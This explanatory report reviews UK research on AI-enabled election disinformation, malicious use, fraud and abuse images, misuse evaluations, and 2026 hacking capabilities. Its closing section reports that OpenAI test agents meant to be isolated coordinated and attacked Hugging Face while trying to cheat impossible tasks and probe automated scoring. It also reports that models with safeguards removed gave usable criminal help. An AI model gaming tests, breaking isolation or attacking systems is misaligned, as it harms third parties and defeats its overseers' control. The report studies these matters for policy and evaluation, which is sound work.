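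OpenAI concluded that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. This strongly supports what Janjeva and colleagues wrote in 2023, but OpenAI's reports do not cover operators who run models on their own computers. *AI Propaganda Factories* (Olejnik, 2025) argues that serious operators have good reason to avoid services like ChatGPT, because the provider can detect them and shut them down. Some evidence also suggests that AI could take over distribution. *We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation* describes a simulation in which AI agents published and amplified material and adjusted their campaign to the response, though a simulation cannot show that they would reach real voters.

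The 2023 forecasts of better and more personalised propaganda have less support so far. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) contrasts the sophisticated campaigns researchers expected with the "AI slop" propagandists use. In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) expects AI to change political attitudes mainly through large volumes of plausible information, with little need for psychological profiling. On this view, Janjeva and colleagues were right to expect more content but may have overestimated the value of tailoring it.

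### Why no measured effect does not mean no effect

To find out whether fakes changed a result, researchers would need to know how the same people would have voted without them. Each election happens only once, and voters encounter much else besides deepfakes. An opinion poll could not reliably detect a shift of half a percentage point, because its normal error is larger than that. Such a shift would not matter in a landslide like Labour's in 2024, but it could decide a close race. In the Netherlands, the PVV finished narrowly behind the centrist D66, each with just under 17% of the vote, according to International IDEA.

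Researchers often cannot tell how many people saw a fake. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence* notes that bots may inflate the figures for reach and engagement, and that platforms have an incentive to make their content look popular. HEIO asked Meta for access to its advertising data in August 2025 and received it a week after the Dutch had voted.

Counts of AI content also depend on what researchers include. The magazine Wired documented 78 deepfakes across all the world's elections in 2024, while HEIO found more than ten times as many AI posts in one country. HEIO counted every synthetic image, and about half of its images were generic illustrations, such as landscapes. CETaS's figure of 16 for the UK covers only confirmed cases that went viral, so it is a poor guide to the number of fakes shared in private groups.

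If Stockwell is right that there were few fakes and that they mostly reached people who already agreed with them, AI is unlikely to have had a large effect on the 2024 results. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) goes further, arguing that people have overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed it in 2024. The evidence against a large effect that year is reasonably good, but the evidence against a small one is much weaker, and none of it shows what newer models will do.

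### Harm from the alarm itself

Warnings about deepfakes can also make people doubt things that are real. During the 2024 UK campaign, a Reform UK candidate's profile picture looked AI-edited, and a rumour spread that he did not exist. He was real, and he received online abuse. Stockwell blamed persistent speculation about AI for allowing such theories to thrive, and told MPs that too much speculation could damage confidence in election results.

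The 2023 report by Janjeva and colleagues recommended that Ofcom, the communications regulator, run campaigns teaching people how easily AI can imitate well-known politicians. Such a campaign might help someone recognise a fake Starmer recording, but it might also lead them to dismiss a genuine one. It would have to teach people how to check a recording as well as warn them that it could be fake.

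It is uncertain how much damage the alarm has done. *AI False Information and Electoral Integrity Perceptions* (2025), an Australian study, found that people still had strong confidence in the core procedures of the 2025 federal election. Where surveys link worry about AI to distrust of government, the reason may be that people who already distrust government are more inclined to worry.

### UK rules since 2023

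Janjeva and colleagues also recommended that the Electoral Commission, which regulates UK elections, work with Ofcom before the next general election on rules for parties' use of generative AI, including which uses they had to document with the Commission. Weeks before that election, Stockwell said there was still "no clear guidance" on preventing the use of AI to mislead voters, according to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute warns of AI threats to general election*. In January 2025 he told MPs that online campaign material had to carry an imprint identifying it as such, but parties did not have to disclose any AI editing. He proposed that campaign adverts carry an embedded record of who had edited them and how.

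Rules for political parties would have missed much of what happened. Members of the public made most of the viral fakes in the UK, and the most successful Dutch page was not an official party account. Regulators also cannot count on people to declare their use of AI. Only 32% of the AI posts that HEIO found carried a label, and the platform had added most of those labels.

The Electoral Commission has since concentrated on finding fakes quickly. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that the Commission used AI to analyse about three million posts during the local elections of May 2026. The system flagged 147 items for staff to review, and the Commission referred ten seriously misleading ones to social media companies or the police. Its chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, said these had little effect. The Commission aims to warn a candidate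 within three hours of a fake's appearance, before it goes viral, and to look for its maker later. This addresses the 2023 worry about last-minute fakes more directly than a register of parties' AI use would.

A candidate who receives a warning may still have little legal recourse. In October 2025 a fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that the Metropolitan Police told him the video did not meet the legal test for a crime. The Online Safety Act would probably cover only sexualised deepfakes of politicians, and suing an anonymous account for defamation is slow and expensive. Peers asked for a ban during debate on the Representation of the People Bill, but ministers refused, saying there is no "reliable" way to tell what is AI-generated. That objection is weaker against the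 2023 proposal that parties declare their own use of AI, although regulators would still need a way to catch parties that did not. *Loose ends* (Kambo, 2026) reports that the Electoral Commission wants Parliament to strengthen the bill in its final stages.

Rangarajan has also said he believes the Commission has detected signs of "algorithmic bias" in at least one UK election, meaning that a platform showed users more posts from one political side and fewer from another. The posts could all be genuine, and neither a ban on deepfakes nor a register would solve the problem. He said UK law currently offers no remedy for it.

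## Malicious use and serious online crime

Pranksters and party supporters made many of the election fakes. In two other publications, Janjeva and his co-authors studied people with more dangerous aims, such as hackers, terrorists and fraudsters. The first was a July 2024 briefing paper, *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities* (Janjeva, Mercer and colleagues, 2024), which he wrote with Sarah Mercer, Anna Gausen and Tvesha Sippy. Mercer and Gausen had also worked on the 2023 report. The four drew on published research and the views of government practitioners to forecast how AI might help people write malicious code, radicalise others, obtain instructions for weapons and plan attacks.

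### Inflection points

The forecasts centre on inflection points, which are changes in technology, regulation or use after which risk rises much faster. A model that helps a skilled hacker write malware slightly faster adds little risk. But if a model could write working malware on its own, people who can't program could use it too, and the number of possible attackers would jump.

CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, summarises the developments that might mark such a jump. The table lists them alongside what Janjeva and colleagues found in 2023.

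| Threat | Position in the 2023 report | Possible inflection points |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | AI helps less skilled people experiment with attacks | AI writes sophisticated malware on its own, cooperates in malicious teams or uses advanced programming tools |
| Radicalisation | Early experiments, mostly with propaganda | AI becomes more socially aware and persuasive, or better at using outside documents to tailor its messages |
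| Weapon instruction and attack planning | Information is easier to find, but practical skill is still a barrier | AI adapts to the user's circumstances, or works with specialised AI tools and automated targeting systems |

Specialists disagreed about how close the first of these was. *Generative AI in Cyber Security* (Mercer and Watson, 2024) describes a split between those who feared sophisticated new threats and others who thought AI merely automated the assembly of malicious code already on the internet.

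The items in CREST's list are hard to use as a warning system because they have no thresholds. A model becomes more persuasive gradually, and officials could argue for a long time about whether it had become persuasive enough to matter. The same advances also have good uses, and CREST points out that a more socially aware model might help extremists but would also help people in marketing and fundraising.

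### Whether attackers will adopt AI

Earlier studies focused on changes in the technology. Janjeva and colleagues also examined whether malicious people were ready to use it, because a new capability may make little difference to a group that distrusts it or already has methods that work.

At the October 2023 workshop on terrorism, one participant thought jihadists would be reluctant to let a chatbot speak for them, because they care about the authenticity of their message. The same participant thought the extreme right cared more about the message than about who wrote it. Other groups might prefer practical uses, such as vetting people who want to join a closed group.

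In the 2023 report, Janjeva and colleagues concluded that AI might be more useful for glorifying terrorism than for recruiting terrorists. Propaganda for a willing audience is easy to produce, whereas radicalisation usually begins with a trusted contact. Later evidence supports the point about propaganda. CREST reports that a media arm of Islamic State has used AI-generated news presenters in programmes resembling those of CNN and Al Jazeera. Concern for authenticity evidently did not stop jihadists from using AI to present their propaganda, though this does not show that they let AI decide its content.

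Wider social changes can also alter the risk. If people come to depend on AI, their own technical skills may decline. Governments may find it harder to oversee models if developers can train them across many scattered computers.

### Three layers of evaluation

A test of a model alone cannot answer questions about attackers or society. Janjeva and colleagues therefore recommended sociotechnical evaluation, using a framework from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind. The framework has three layers:

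- **Capability** covers what the model and its components can do, such as how often it makes factual errors.
- **Human interaction** covers who uses the model, for what purpose, and how it affects them.
- **Systemic impact** covers the model's effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

The 2023 report had already applied the layers to election disinformation. At the capability layer, testers might ask a model to produce many memes on one false theme, or to rewrite a news story from a different viewpoint. At the human interaction layer, they would test whether people can tell the output from real content and whether it changes their minds. They would also measure how much help the model needs from a skilled operator, since a model that needs a lot of help would be hard for a propagandist to use on a large scale. At the systemic layer, they would look at trust in the media,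 the availability of open models and the likely margin of the vote, which could make the same model a much greater risk in one country than in another.

Weidinger and colleagues collected all the evaluations of generative AI they knew of up to 10 October 2023. According to CREST, 85.6% of these evaluations dealt with capabilities, 5.3% with human interaction and 9.1% with systemic impact. These figures are not specific to research on crime or terrorism, because the collection covered many kinds of harm, including stereotyping. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some evaluations, though they would have had to miss a great many to overturn the result.

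Capability tests can miss the effect of a long and intimate relationship with a chatbot. Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, received a nine-year sentence in October 2023. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion he created on the chatbot app Replika, which encouraged his plan. Testers who checked single replies might have caught the encouragement, but they would have learned little about how the relationship affected him. A University of Surrey study cited in the 2023 report found that Replika tends to accentuate negative feelings its users already have, but nobody can know whether Chail would have acted without the chatbot.

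### The cost of more realistic tests

Research on hacking supports the argument for looking beyond capability. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a model's success on a hacking exercise, which many researchers treat as direct evidence of danger, gives limited insight into what attackers will do. Attackers also care whether the model saves money or makes an attack easier to repeat on many targets.

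But the outer layers are much harder to measure. Weidinger and colleagues accept that societies are complex and noisy, and that researchers may not learn a system's direct effects until after its release. Crime is even harder to study because criminals hide their methods and researchers cannot ask volunteers to defraud real people. Terrorism is harder still because so few people become radicalised.

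Gausen later helped produce one of the more realistic tests of criminal misuse, with colleagues at the AI Security Institute. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. Police and policy experts checked that the scenarios were realistic. Each test had twelve requests that followed a fraud from planning to expansion, and the team scored the replies from 1 for a refusal to 6 for a tool that could carry out the task with little human direction.

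Most models gave little help. In 88.5% of cases, the model refused or offered only generic information, which scored 1 or 2 for usable material. Only 5.6% of replies contained material that a criminal could use immediately, or something more advanced. Models gave more help when a request hid its criminal purpose, but they still rarely provided anything ready to use.

These results are reassuring about the models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, but less so about fraud in general. The tests covered only text, while much of the reported AI fraud involves fake images and video. A fraudster can also ask repeatedly and keep the best answer, so the average reply may matter less than the occasional useful one.

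Realistic testing also takes a lot of work, and the need for expert checks limited the study to three scenarios. Mai and colleagues had no comparison group doing the same task with a search engine, so they had experts judge whether a reply was better than a web search. They also used another AI model to grade the replies, and it agreed with human graders on usable material somewhat less than the humans agreed with one another. The study still mostly measures capability, since it cannot show whether a real victim would have sent money. But police knowledge of how fraud works made it a much better capability test, and drawing on that knowledge may be the most practical way to apply the 2024 paper's advice.

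### Fraud, scams and abuse images

Janjeva's second publication on malicious use, *AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025), covered crimes that were already happening. CETaS and Lancaster University published it in March 2025, and its lead author was Joe Burton, a professor of international security at Lancaster. Over four months, the team consulted and interviewed people in government, industry and law enforcement in the UK and Europe.

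Burton, Janjeva and their co-authors found widespread evidence of a "substantial acceleration" in criminal use of AI, though it was still at an early stage. They saw this most clearly in financial crime, phishing, romance scams and child sexual abuse material. Their interviews, like those for the 2023 report, cannot show how often the harm occurs.

The 2023 report explains why AI was likely to change fraud early. Fraudsters used to choose between sending a crude message to many people and writing a convincing one for a few. With AI models, they can send many people convincing messages adapted to each target. Phishing also requires little skill beyond language, which is what these models are best at.

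Romance scams also depend on language, but over a much longer period, because the criminal has to win the victim's trust before asking for money. Burton and his co-authors warned that AI helps criminals exploit people's psychological vulnerabilities. Mai and colleagues put the annual cost of romance fraud in the UK at £106 million, though that includes fraud committed without AI.

The people Janjeva and colleagues interviewed in 2023 disagreed about voice cloning. Some considered the technical problem "solved". One said that a cloned voice would fool a relative who received a distressed call, but questioned whether it would fool someone examining the recording forensically. There were no reliable ways to measure how convincing a clone was, and much of the evidence in the media was anecdotal. The 2023 report recommended that industry and academic specialists develop such measures and test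 them across accents and languages.

In child abuse cases, realistic AI images make it harder for police to find children who need help. Investigators may spend time searching for a child who does not exist, or dismiss a photograph of a real victim as AI-generated. Some images are partly real, as when an offender puts a real child's face on another body. The people interviewed in 2023 stressed that AI-generated abuse images are illegal and distressing in themselves, and feared that easy access to image generators would normalise abuse.

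Burton and his co-authors were also concerned about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They singled out new Chinese systems with fewer safeguards, according to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce* (2025). The 2026 fraud tests support the general concern by showing that removing safeguards matters. Two models modified to remove their safeguards produced material ready for criminal use, or something more advanced, in 22.5% of replies, about four times the rate for all models. Both came from Western companies, Meta and Mistral, so the tests don't show that Chinese models are especially dangerous.

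### Proposals for police and government

The 2025 report's main recommendation was to create an AI Crime Taskforce within the National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads the UK's work against serious and organised crime. The taskforce would collect data from police forces, keep a central database of the AI tools that criminals misuse, and study what prevents criminals from adopting AI so that the authorities could strengthen those barriers. It would give a specific team responsibility for the readiness discussed in the 2024 paper. Because so much online crime crosses borders, the report also proposed a working group at Europol, the EU's police agency.

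Burton and his co-authors wanted police to adopt AI faster. Janjeva said agencies needed to respond to criminals by "combatting AI with AI", according to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*. AI could help investigators keep up with automated fraud, but police who trusted a faulty tool could accuse innocent people, as the Post Office did when it trusted faulty software.

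According to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency responds to AI crime warning*, the NCA promised to "closely examine" the recommendations, but this did not commit it to creating a taskforce. The government has since decided to merge the agency with Counter Terrorism Policing in a new National Police Service. The merger might make it easier to share data on criminal uses of AI, but it could also delay new projects.

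The report's advice on testing has had a clearer result. Burton and his co-authors asked the AI Security Institute to make fraud an immediate priority and to base its tests on police intelligence. Mai and colleagues did both in a 2026 study, which cites a CETaS briefing on romance fraud. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes a wider programme on criminal misuse, including tests of audio, images and video. The institute's researchers also try to determine whether AI has reached "inflection points", the term Janjeva and colleagues used in 2024. The institute does not credit CETaS for the programme, so the report may have been only one of several influences.

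One of the 2023 report's two proposals about models that produce child abuse images was that the Home Office should clarify the law on models trained on such images, and on people who exchange the model files without exchanging pictures. Janjeva and colleagues compared this with the law on 3D-printed guns in New South Wales, where in 2015 it became an offence to possess or distribute the digital designs as well as the weapons. The UK government took a similar approach in the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, which contained an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool designed to generate child abuse images. A general-purpose model accidentally trained on some abuse images would be a harder case.

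The second proposal was that the NCA and INTERPOL should build a database of models used to make abuse images, to complement the UK's existing database of the images. The new database might eventually help police detect when criminals were using a known model. But offenders can modify open-weight models, so investigators would need a way to recognise altered versions.

### The National Crime Agency's 2026 assessment

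The National Crime Agency's *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026) supports much of the 2025 report. The agency considers it almost certain that technology is reshaping organised crime on a large scale. It has seen the use of AI most clearly in increasingly realistic child abuse images and more effective fraud, two of the areas that Burton and his co-authors had named. It also agrees that AI lets people with little technical expertise commit crimes.

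However, the agency found no overall change in the threat from child sexual abuse, fraud or cybercrime in the year to September 2025. Recorded child sexual abuse offences in England and Wales rose by 3%, to 104,266. Fraud and cybercrime did more harm than the year before, but the agency attributes this to several damaging ransomware attacks and a rise in scams that combine romance with fake investments. It mentions increasingly sophisticated social engineering, which AI may have assisted, but does not say how much of the harm was due to AI.

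Both assessments could be right if criminals are using AI for offences they would have committed anyway, because AI-enabled crime would then grow quickly while total crime changed much less. To check this, police would need to record which offences involved AI and how. This was one of the taskforce's intended jobs.

### Software flaws and hacking agents

Cyberattack capabilities advanced faster in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A month later, some cybersecurity specialists thought governments had overreacted, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

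*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes finding a software flaw from developing an exploit, a way to use a known flaw to make software do something its owner does not allow. The debate often confused these two skills. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

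The improvement in finding flaws was less certain. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded for 21 major organisations was 262% above its 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. When Mythos Preview examined curl, which is heavily checked software, it found only one minor flaw. AI had also been getting better at finding flaws before Mythos. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* dates the first previously unknown flaw found by an AI model to 2024, and reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 after its release in February 2026.

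The jump in exploit development is close to what Janjeva and colleagues meant by an inflection point, at least in capability. How much it raises the risk depends on who can use it. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that these models work best with a skilled person in control. That might keep novices out, but Lee Klarich of the security company Palo Alto Networks noted that experienced attackers already know how to exploit software. Epoch AI expects that if such capabilities became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

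The 2024 paper's idea that AI systems might cooperate in malicious teams also came closer to reality. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated began exchanging messages. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how one agent assigned work to hundreds of others. METR, which evaluates AI models, relied heavily on AI tools to analyse the records and warns that the tools were often unreliable, but its investigators also had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files to work from.

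No criminal directed these agents. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scoring worked. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* distinguishes between a model that obeys a criminal, which is dangerous but not misaligned, and one that pursues goals its operators did not intend. The Hugging Face attack involved both dangerous capabilities and a loss of control.

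Janjeva and colleagues' work on attackers' readiness does not explain this incident, because they had expected a malicious person to decide whether to adopt AI. The 2023 idea of improper AI adoption comes closer because it covers harm without hostile intent, but it is more about people who use AI carelessly than agents that break the rules of a test. The taskforce proposed in 2025 would not have helped, since it would track criminal groups and the agents belonged to OpenAI.
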